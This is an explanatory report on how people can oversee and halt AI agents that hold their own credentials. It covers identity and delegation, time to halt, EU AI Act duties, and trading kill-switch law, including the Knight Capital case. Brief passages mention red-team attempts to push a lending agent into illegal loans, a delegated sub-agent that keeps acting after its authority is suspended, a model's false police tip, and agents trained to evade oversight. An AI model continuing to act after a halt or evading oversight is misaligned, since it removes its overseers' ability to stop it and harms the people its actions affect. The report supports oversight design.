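# Human oversight and halting of AI agents that run under their own non-human identity

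## What are a non-human identity, a human principal and a halt?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools and carry out a task over many steps. Organisations use agents to deploy code, answer customers and process applications, often with no person watching each step. For this work, an agent has to log in to other systems, such as a database, a mail server or a payment service. Some agents use a person's account, while others have a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that belongs to software. Under laws and official guidance, a human should be able to oversee and stop certain automated systems, and giving an agent its own identity changes who can do so.

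The harness is the software around the model. It holds the agent's memory, passes it tools and executes its actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of the loop. The harness gives the model a list of tools with descriptions, the model produces a structured request to use one, and the harness carries out the request and returns the result. The model then produces its next request. Because the model only produces text, the harness does all the sending, paying and deleting, and the credentials are kept in it or near it. This is why even a convincing instruction to stop does little while the agent can still use its tools, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

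### A lending agent

A hypothetical consumer lender uses an agent that has its own service identity, an account in the lender's directory that belongs only to the agent. When a loan application arrives through the website, the agent orders a credit report from an outside bureau and starts a sub-agent (a second agent, with authority derived from the first) to check the applicant's payslips and bank statements. After the sub-agent returns its findings, the agent approves or refuses the loan and emails the applicant a letter. If it approves the loan, it also instructs the payment system to release the money. The agent runs day and night, and credit officers review a sample of its decisions and any complaints.

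The lender is invented, but a real lender could plausibly use such a system. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* mentions consumer mortgage lenders among the firms that might hire Scale AI to test an agent before launch. Scale AI's testers attack the agent, for example by trying to get it to make a loan on illegal terms.

### How an agent proves who it is

The lending agent must pass two checks before it can access the bureau's records. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may take the requested action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail in different ways. For example, an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for its request.

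A simple way for a program to authenticate is through a service account, a directory entry much like an employee's. An API key is simpler still. It is a secret string that the program sends with each request, and prototypes tend to use one because it takes minutes to set up. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) point out in *Back to the Future* that such a key does not prove identity. Anyone who gets the string can call the service, usually with broad access, and people leave these strings in configuration files and logs.

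In OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, the agent registers as a client with a separate server and proves its identity there. The server then issues an access token, a time-limited digital pass that can also specify what its holder may do. The agent shows the token to each system it calls, and the system uses it to decide whether to accept the request. How long the token lasts and whether anyone can cancel it early matter a good deal when somebody wants to stop the agent.

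A workload identity is assigned to a running process. Under SPIFFE, a framework for issuing such identities, a server verifies properties of the process, then issues it a short-lived certificate or token and automatically replaces it. The same agent may run as thousands of processes at once, and the infrastructure uses workload identities to tell them apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) states that the certificate proves a connection is with a trusted process but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

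An agent's identity is the name under which other systems know it, and a credential is the proof that goes with that name. In Entra, Microsoft's directory service, an agent identity has no credentials of its own; a parent object called a blueprint holds them and obtains tokens whose subject is the agent identity. More commonly, one agent accumulates several credentials. The lending agent could easily have a directory account, a key for the credit bureau, an OAuth client for the mail system and another for payments. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue execution roles, API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and the chains of trust between services before anything goes wrong.

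Several agents can also share one credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. These figures are second-hand, so I would treat them as approximate. If six agents share a key and one misbehaves, revoking the key to stop that agent also removes access for the other five.

### Whose authority the agent uses

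Suppose the lender had skipped the service identity and given the agent a loan officer's password. Fisher and Galluzzo say that handing over personal and company logins has quickly become a common way to get agents working. Every other system would then record the agent's actions as the officer's. The officer could stop the agent by changing the password, at least once any open sessions expired, and help desk staff with the right access could stop it by locking the account. But locking the account would also lock out the officer, and the logs wouldn't show which actions were the agent's. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

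Under delegation, the officer signs in and approves a limited set of actions, and the authorization server issues a token that identifies both the officer and the agent acting for them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends this "on-behalf-of" arrangement over impersonation because the record then shows who gave the authority and which agent used it. The officer can stop the agent by withdrawing consent, and an administrator can block it without affecting the officer's account. Logging out may not be enough, because Microsoft supports refresh tokens, which let an agent obtain new access tokens and continue delegated work in the background. If the officer leaves the company, the delegated authority ought to end with the officer's account, since many firms connect their directories to the personnel system so that accounts close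 when people leave.

The lending agent as described uses neither arrangement. It authenticates with its own credentials and has its own permissions, a set-up Microsoft recommends for scheduled tasks, monitoring and other work that needs no user. An agent of this kind may also have a user account and a mailbox, so that it looks like an employee in the directory. It keeps running when users log out, and it will go on lending if the manager who commissioned it resigns. An employee's leaving date in the personnel system triggers the removal of their access, but an agent has no leaving date unless someone sets one.

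Anyone with administrative rights over the agent's identity, its harness or the systems it calls can technically stop it. At a medium-sized lender, that might be four people in three departments, none of whom knows much about credit. The agent's own identity makes stopping it easier in one respect, because an administrator can disable that identity without locking out a member of staff, and can see in the logs what the agent did. But no one has the job of stopping the agent by default, as someone does in the other two arrangements, so the lender has to appoint someone.

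Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. How to bind them is unsettled. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to do it in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project's page at NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still lists it as soliciting comments. The page is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with "SI", for super intelligence, replacing "AI". South describes experimental work on a directory format that lists an owner for every agent.

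South notes that the same agent may work independently at one moment and on a user's behalf the next. If a loan officer asks the lending agent to reopen a file, that task could run on the officer's delegated authority while the overnight queue runs on the agent's own. Blocking the officer would then stop work on the file but not on the queue, so who can stop the agent needs to be decided for each kind of work it does.

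### The people, and four things they may want

In security writing, a "principal" is anything that holds authority, including software. Surapani and colleagues arrange principals in five layers: the human user, the operating organisation, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. They treat the human user as the source of all legitimate authority in the layers below. In the narrower sense that matters for halting, a human principal is the named person on whose authority the agent acts and who has the power to stop it. At the lender, this might be the head of consumer lending. No token carries her name, so she holds this role only if the lender has recorded her appointment and given her the means to stop the agent.

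An overseer is a natural person whom an organisation assigns to oversee a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The lender's credit officers could fill that role. An overseer may or may not also be the human principal. A credit officer who can spot a bad decision may have no rights over the agent's account.

These people can intervene in several ways that are often confused in everyday speech. To override is to disregard, change or reverse one output or action while the agent may keep running. To revoke is to withdraw a credential so that other systems refuse it. To halt is to end all further action by the agent, including actions already queued or passed to a sub-agent. A safe state is a condition in which the system can be left stopped without causing further harm. Australian guidance already separates some of these. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) lists adjusting an agent's actions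 and stopping the system as distinct powers, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) separates reversing actions from mechanisms to interrupt or halt the agent.

A day at the lender shows how far apart they can lie:

- At ten in the morning a credit officer reverses a refusal. That is an override, and the agent has already moved on to the next applicant.
- At noon an administrator revokes the key for the credit bureau. The bureau now turns the agent away, but the agent has reports on thirty applicants in hand and continues to approve loans and release money.
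- At three an engineer restores the key, and then shuts down the harness and the sub-agent and empties the queue. This is a halt. Every credential still works and no decision has changed. It is not a safe state, because a couple who received an approval letter at two are due to complete a purchase tomorrow with money that nobody is now going to send.
- Late that evening, with the couple paid and the agent running again, the queue happens to be empty and no applicant is waiting for anything. The lender could stop the agent now and harm no one. The system is in a safe state, and nobody has overridden, revoked or halted anything to get it there.

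The definition of a halt includes sub-agents because they can keep acting after an operator suspends the main agent's authority. An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, imagines a military logistics system in which an operator suspends the agent's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen shows the order as acknowledged, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. By the definition above, no halt has taken place.

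### Time to halt

A halt also takes time, and the clock starts before anyone knows there is a problem. Time to halt runs from the first harmful action to the agent's last action:

time to halt = detection + decision + trigger + propagation + completion of work in progress

Suppose the lender's sub-agent starts misreading payslips at 9 a.m. and the agent approves loans for people who cannot repay them. The timings below are invented.

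| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A credit officer notices the pattern in the afternoon sample | 360 |
| Decision | The officer reaches the head of lending, who weighs the cost of stopping and decides | 40 |
| Trigger | Someone finds the right console, logs in and gives the order | 5 |
| Propagation | The order reaches the harness, the sub-agent and every system that accepts the agent's requests | 15 |
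| Completion | Payments already under way go through | 10 |

The total is 430 minutes. If the agent releases one bad £5,000 loan every ten minutes, it will release 43 in that time, worth £215,000 in total. Instant propagation would prevent one or two of them, while halving the time to detection would prevent 18.

Real incidents can be far more lopsided than that. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a piece by an executive at a security vendor, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. According to Eurasia Review, the UK AI Security Institute ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers in July. That hour covers all the stages after detection, but the setting was very favourable because a specialist institute was watching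 its own experiment.

When an agent has several parts, they go through the last two stages in parallel, so the slowest part sets the time. Suppose the lender's harness stops one minute after the order with nothing in progress, but the payment system keeps accepting the agent's requests until 15 minutes after the order and then takes 10 more minutes to finish them. The tail is 25 minutes, though timing only the harness would give one minute.

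## What does the EU AI Act require, and does an agent's own identity breach it?

Two articles of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, deal with stopping a system. Article 14 covers design and applies to the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 26 covers use and applies to the deployer, which uses the system under its authority. Neither article mentions accounts or credentials, so the lending agent does not break the law by having its own identity. An agent that nobody can stop may well break it, but whether the provider or the lender is at fault depends on which arrangement is missing.

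### Which agents the duties cover

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Others are high-risk because they are intended for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education and assessing creditworthiness.

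The Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents nevertheless meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, and that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. The paper places an agent that assesses individuals' creditworthiness under point 5(b) of Annex III, which makes it high-risk. That point concerns natural persons, so the same software would fall outside it if the lender served only companies.

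An agent's power over other systems does not determine whether the Act classes it as high-risk. For an agent that writes, runs and deploys code, Nannini and colleagues list transparency rules and, in some cases, product cybersecurity law, but no high-risk category. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 may therefore not apply to an agent that could delete a company's production database, even though they all apply to one that only ranks job applicants.

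Having a credit officer sign off each loan would not take the lender's agent out of the high-risk class under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, in the Commission's view, human involvement does not affect classification because it changes neither a system's purpose nor its area of use. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but only if they do no profiling, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The lending agent does not qualify because it automatically evaluates each applicant's income and credit history, which is profiling under EU data protection law.

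None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the lending agent and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the legislator chose fixed dates that do not depend on whether technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

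The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. It does require the Commission to identify, by August 2027, products for which it can limit Articles 9 to 15 because product law already gives equal protection. Article 14 may therefore become narrower for some Annex I products, but not for lending agents.

Systems already in service before the relevant date have a separate exemption. If the lender puts its agent into service in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the agent's design changes significantly. It is unsettled whether a new underlying language model counts as a significant change. If it does, the exemption could be short-lived, because companies replace these models often. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

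### What the provider has to build

Arguments about halting an agent depend on a few phrases in Article 14 of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on its page *Article 14*. The Article sets out the properties that high-risk systems must have, and Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for ensuring they have them (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

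Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. The lending agent runs day and night, so an overseer must be able to see what it is doing and step in at any hour. The paragraph covers the system's design and doesn't oblige anyone to watch the agent.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the agent starts refusing applicants from one ethnic group, it clearly creates such a risk. The lender's own losses aren't on the list, so a run of bad loans that costs only the lender money is mainly a matter for other rules.

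Paragraph 3 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The seller of the lending agent could put a stop control on the officers' dashboard, or write a procedure for the lender's administrator to close the queue, shut down the harness and disable the service identity.

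Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. A credit officer should know, for instance, which kinds of payslip the sub-agent tends to misread.
- (b) They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.
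- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available.
- (d) They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A credit officer might take one application away from the agent, or turn a refusal into an approval.
- (e) They must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

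Point (d) works best when there is time between the output and its effect. If a program produces a credit score and an officer reads it before deciding, the officer can ignore it. The lending agent sends the payment instruction itself, and the borrower may have spent the money by the time an officer disagrees. The officer can still change the decision in the lender's records, but that won't bring the money back. For (d) to be of any use with such an agent, the provider would probably have to build in a delay or an approval step before payments.

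Point (e) is similarly complicated because its wording is "intervene … or interrupt". A provider could argue that it satisfies (e) by letting officers pause individual loans, with no means of stopping the whole agent. The grammar allows this reading, but it gives little weight to the words about a stop button. Point (e) also refers to a safe state. In the earlier example, an engineer shut down the harness and left a couple without the money for their house purchase. A stop that does this every time may fall short of (e) even though it halts the agent completely.

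The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities. The program that only produces a score may not need a separate stop function, because people can ignore the score. But a provider would struggle to argue that a stop function is disproportionate for an agent that approves loans and releases money overnight, because paragraph 3 requires more oversight as autonomy increases.

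Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, so it doesn't affect lending. It requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

### What the deployer has to arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the part of the Act that sets out the lender's duties as deployer. Paragraph 1 requires the lender to use the system according to the provider's instructions. Paragraph 2 requires it to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Paragraph 3 leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources for this, so it can choose credit officers, an operations team or anyone else who meets the conditions.

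At the lender, authority to stop the agent has an organisational side and a technical side. The credit officer's job description may permit her to stop it, but this is of little use if she can't log in to the console. An administrator may have every permission in the directory and still believe that only the head of lending can order a stop.

Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the lender has reason to think that the agent, used as instructed, may present a risk to applicants' health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the agent. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

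Staff can suspend use of an ordinary office program by not opening it, but the lending agent takes applications straight from the website and keeps working until somebody halts it. A lender with no working halt could therefore be unable to suspend use when the risk appears, as paragraph 5 requires. This duty is also stricter than Article 14(4)(e) in one respect, because "as appropriate and proportionate" does not qualify it.

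Financial institutions that are subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law fulfil the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. This concession refers only to monitoring. A lender might argue that it also covers the duties to inform and to suspend, because they are in the same subparagraph, but it is safer to assume that the lender must still suspend a dangerous agent.

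A lender can be a deployer without having any technical control over the agent. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes the guidelines the Commission published in November on the Act's transparency rules. Under those guidelines, deployer status depends on responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, and this "does not necessarily require technical control". The guidelines concern Article 50, but the Act has a single definition of a deployer. A lender that rents an agent running entirely on the seller's servers would therefore still have the duties in Article 26, and would need a contract requiring the seller to stop the agent when the lender's overseer says so.

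### Does an agent that nobody can stop fail Article 14?

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) conclude in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that an agent with its own identity breaches Article 14 if no person has the power to stop it, even if nobody attacks it. They deployed agents to check customers' identities for a consumer credit product, and their paper matches known threats to agents with duties under financial regulation. They reason from the requirement that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, and add that a more autonomous agent needs stronger oversight. They also state that Article 14(4) requires the designated overseers to have actual authority to halt the system in any situation.

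The account of effective oversight and autonomy matches Article 14(1) and (3), but the account of Article 14(4) does not match the text. The phrase "in any particular situation" appears in point (d), on declining to use the system or overriding its output, but not in point (e), on stopping the system. "Authority" is a condition in Article 26(2), which binds the deployer, and appears in Article 14 only in the paragraph on biometric identification. Article 14(4) concerns whether the system, as delivered, enables the overseers to stop it.

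This affects who is liable. Suppose a vendor sells the lender an agent with a good stop control and clear instructions, but the lender never gives anyone permission to use the control. Under the current text, the vendor has met its Article 14 duty and the lender has breached Article 26(2). If Article 14 required someone to have actual authority to use the control, the vendor's product would be unlawful because of the lender's failure.

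The agent's non-human identity does not cause the breach. The provider would still be in breach if the agent ran on a loan officer's password and had no stop, but nobody would be if it ran on its own service identity and a trained officer could halt it. As noted earlier, giving an agent its own identity makes it easier to disable but does not by default put anyone in charge of it.

Guda and colleagues are right that a breach doesn't require an attack. Articles 14 and 26(2) require arrangements to be in place before anything goes wrong, so once the duties apply, an authority could find a lender in breach even if its agent has never made a bad loan.

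That description is rarely literally true of a real company, however. An administrator can nearly always shut an agent down, even if doing so is nobody's job. The more common problem is therefore that the agent can be stopped but nobody has been appointed to oversee it, which suggests the deployer is responsible. Based on the wording of the two articles, responsibility would be divided roughly as follows.

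| Situation at the lender | Duty breached | Party in breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no stop, and the provider specified no procedure for one | Article 14(4)(e) | Provider |
| The stop works but regularly leaves borrowers stranded halfway through a loan | Article 14(4)(e), on the safe state | Provider |
| Officers can stop the agent but have no means of reversing a single decision | Article 14(4)(d) | Provider |
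| The provider specified a stop procedure, and the lender never set it up | Article 26(1) | Deployer |
| The stop works, but the lender has assigned nobody to oversight | Article 26(2) | Deployer |
| An assigned officer lacks the permission or training to use the stop | Article 26(2) | Deployer |
| The lender learns of a risk to applicants' rights and keeps the agent running | Article 26(5) | Deployer |
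| The agent has its own identity, and a competent overseer can halt it safely | None | Nobody |

It is less clear whether a lender complies if it assigns oversight to its credit officers but only an administrator can operate the stop. If the administrator is always on call and has been told to stop the agent whenever an officer asks, this could count as a "similar procedure" under Article 14(4)(e), with the administrator as part of the support that Article 26(2) requires. If the officer has to open a ticket and wait until the next working day, she probably lacks the necessary authority.

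The provider and the deployer may also be the same company. The definition of a provider reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that built its agent in-house is therefore responsible for every row of the table. Nannini and colleagues explain that supplying the underlying language model does not by itself make a company the agent's provider.

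A lender can also become a provider under Article 25 by buying a general office agent and using it for credit decisions that put the agent in the high-risk class. The lender must then provide a way to stop software that somebody else wrote. Under the Omnibus, the original seller must help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, the draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the seller's documents and marketing do not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

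Guda and colleagues also call the design of an agent's identity and authorization a compliance artifact, which is more convincing than their reading of paragraph 4. The directory shows who has rights over the agent's account. If the lender claims that a credit officer has authority to stop the agent, but the directory shows that she has no such permission, an inspector has good evidence against the claim. The evidence is incomplete, though, because she may be able to stop the agent through the harness without any rights over its account.

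### How others read the stop duty

The Act, as amended by the Omnibus, is the only binding text discussed here. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that Commission guidelines do not bind companies and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter because they indicate how the Commission will approach a question, and the Commission expects national authorities to follow that approach.

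The most specific official advice on stopping an AI system comes from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), whose guide to Article 14 grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI systems under supervision. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Omnibus. AESIA reads point (e) as requiring a mechanism to deactivate the system, an associated procedure, or both. It treats points (d) and (e) together as the requirements that determine the level of human oversight.

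AESIA distinguishes between a human in the loop, who validates each action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who reviews the system's actions afterwards and may be able to reverse them. AESIA usually recommends the former for high-risk systems and advises against the latter, because the effect on people's rights may be hard to undo. Whichever the deployer chooses, AESIA asks for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a business continuity plan to restore the work it was doing.

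The lending agent probably fails this standard, because it decides alone and credit officers check a sample afterwards, which puts a human on the loop at best. In one of AESIA's worked examples, an automatic system grants public aid, and an official validates the amount for each family before the decision is final. A lender that copied this would have an officer approve every loan, and would lose much of the reason for using an agent.

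AESIA goes further here than Article 14, which requires neither approval of each action nor an immediate stop, and makes all five abilities subject to proportionality. Immediate deactivation can even conflict with the safe state that point (e) requires, a problem AESIA leaves largely to the continuity plan. The guide does not discuss agents, so it does not address whether deactivation extends to sub-agents or queued payments. It is mainly useful as a sign that one national supervisor would expect a stop function whatever the level of autonomy, and would expect the provider's manuals to explain how the deployer can use it.

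Nannini and colleagues consider the Act from the perspective of a company that sells agents. They warn that reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, may produce an agent that evades human oversight. They also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. They think a provider should start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. The same inventory would be a sensible starting point for designing a stop, because a provider that doesn't know every system its agent can reach cannot be sure that the stop covers them all.

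As of early 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the Act, had published no guidance specifically about agents, and the Service Desk described its thinking on them as preliminary. The Commission's draft guidelines in May addressed agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, but only to help decide whether a system is high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reported that guidance on the obligations themselves would follow. The Omnibus has since added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to what that guidance must cover, alongside the design requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It also put the words "Agentic AI" into the Act for the first time, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify systems, but the entry creates no duty to halt an agent.

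The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting a European standard, prEN 18229-1, that may eventually settle more of the detail. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 draft, which was confidential and had not yet gone out for public comment, so they could describe its scope but not its clauses. They reason that any standard for Article 14 has to deal with the gap in oversight that opens when a system carries out many steps by itself. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

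CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026. The lending agent's deadline of 2 December 2027 applies even if they miss that target. A provider without a standard to follow will have to show that its stop function meets the requirements of Article 14 directly.

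## What do other rules require, and what does algorithmic trading show?

Trading firms used software to trade shares automatically long before anyone sold AI agents, and regulators in the United States and the European Union wrote rules for controlling it. These rules are binding and already apply, whereas the stop duty in the EU AI Act starts in December 2027 at the earliest. They are also more specific about what a firm must be able to cancel and who must be reachable when it needs to do so.

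### Kill functionality in EU trading law

After a firm's software sends an order to an exchange, the firm can withdraw it until someone takes the other side of the trade. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure, on every trading venue they are connected to. This covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

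A firm that can cancel "any or all" orders can withdraw just the orders of one faulty algorithm, but only if it knows which orders that algorithm sent. Article 12 therefore also requires the firm to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. For trading firms, this solves the problem the lender has with its six agents, which share one API key and so can only be cut off together.

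A firm can use several controls on several systems, as long as it can cancel all its orders immediately. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2017), said that Article 12 does not in practice oblige a firm to connect its systems so that a single button can cancel all orders in all asset classes.

The rules also require compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, to have at all times either direct access to the kill functionality or contact with someone who has it. They must also be able to reach the people responsible for each algorithm. They need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but they must have enough authority to challenge the traders. The firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for out of hours, so that staff with the right authority can reach each other in time during an emergency.

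The AI Act leaves it unclear whether a lender complies if its credit officers oversee the agent but only an administrator can stop it. Trading law allows this kind of split if the people who oversee the system and those who can stop it can always reach each other. A lender that wanted to defend the same arrangement could reasonably adopt that condition and test whether the administrator answers calls at night.

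Cancelling orders is not a halt in the sense used here, because the algorithm can send new ones a second later. Article 14 of the regulation covers the algorithm itself, and requires the firm to have arrangements for shutting it down, a policy on when to use the kill functionality, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut the algorithm down "without creating disorderly trading conditions", which is close to the AI Act's idea of a safe state. If the shutdown comes after the algorithm has bought shares but before it has made the matching sale, the firm is exposed to price changes, much as the couple were left with an approval letter and no money when the engineer shut down the lending agent.

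Firms must review and test these arrangements every year. They must also check annually that their controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. They run these stress tests away from the live system. Testing at high volume is sensible because a firm is quite likely to need the kill functionality when its systems are busiest.

Some stops need no human decision. Under Article 15, a firm must limit how many times an algorithm can apply its strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the trading system has to disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

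### The US market-access rule

The American rule, Rule 15c3-5, is older. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, whether they trade for themselves or let customers use their access.

The rule focuses on controls applied before an order leaves the firm. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would push a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. Each year the broker must review whether the controls are effective, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

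None of these requirements corresponds directly to Article 12. However, the rule does impose a general duty to have controls and procedures that manage the risks of market access. In 2013 the SEC had to decide what that duty meant for a firm that had failed to stop its own software.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The facts below come from the SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

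Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. A function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

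In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

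The faulty code then processed 212 parent orders and sent millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the router ran. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

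Senior staff saw large positions building up at the market open, in an internal account with a $2 million limit, so detection was not the main problem. But the monitoring program did not show the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. It was also not connected to the software that sent orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible. The EU's tracing requirement is aimed at this kind of difficulty.

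Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight lacked both a decision to shut down its router, SMARS, and a procedure for making one. Its engineers probably had the technical access to do it, since they could change the software on every server during trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally, and that it needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a malfunctioning system. The engineers tried to repair the router while it was live, as engineers tend to do when nobody has told them that they may disconnect it first and find the cause later.

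If Knight had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million at the average rate of loss. This figure is rough because the losses were not spread evenly, but it gives an idea of how much money that decision would have saved. A second technician checking the installation could have prevented the whole incident at almost no cost.

The EU's kill functionality would have done little for Knight by itself, because it cancels orders that have not yet been executed, and Knight's losses came from executed orders. The automatic limit on repeated executions and the arrangements for shutting down an algorithm would have been more useful. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, which stopped trading when losses went over a limit, but Knight hadn't put anything similar on the router.

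When the market-access rule came in, Knight's compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, another desk lost nearly $7.5 million after test data got into live trading, and Knight fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. An organisation that assesses its AI agents by listing the controls it already has could easily make the same mistake.

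Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the market-access rule. The SEC treated the lack of guidance on disconnecting as a breach of the general duty to manage risk, even though the requirements it cited do not mention a kill switch. Organisations outside the EU that run agents may likewise first learn from an enforcement action that a regulator interprets a general duty to control automated systems as including the ability to stop them.

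### Where the comparison holds, and where it breaks

Trading algorithms and AI agents both use a firm's access to act on outside systems faster than people can. The split between parent and child orders also resembles the split between an agent and its sub-agents. One part of Knight's system had detected that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received this information and kept sending child orders for them. Several of the trading rules therefore have plausible counterparts at the lender.

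| Trading rule | Counterpart for the lending agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel all unexecuted orders | Withdraw queued payments and unsent letters | Only for actions that wait somewhere before they take effect |
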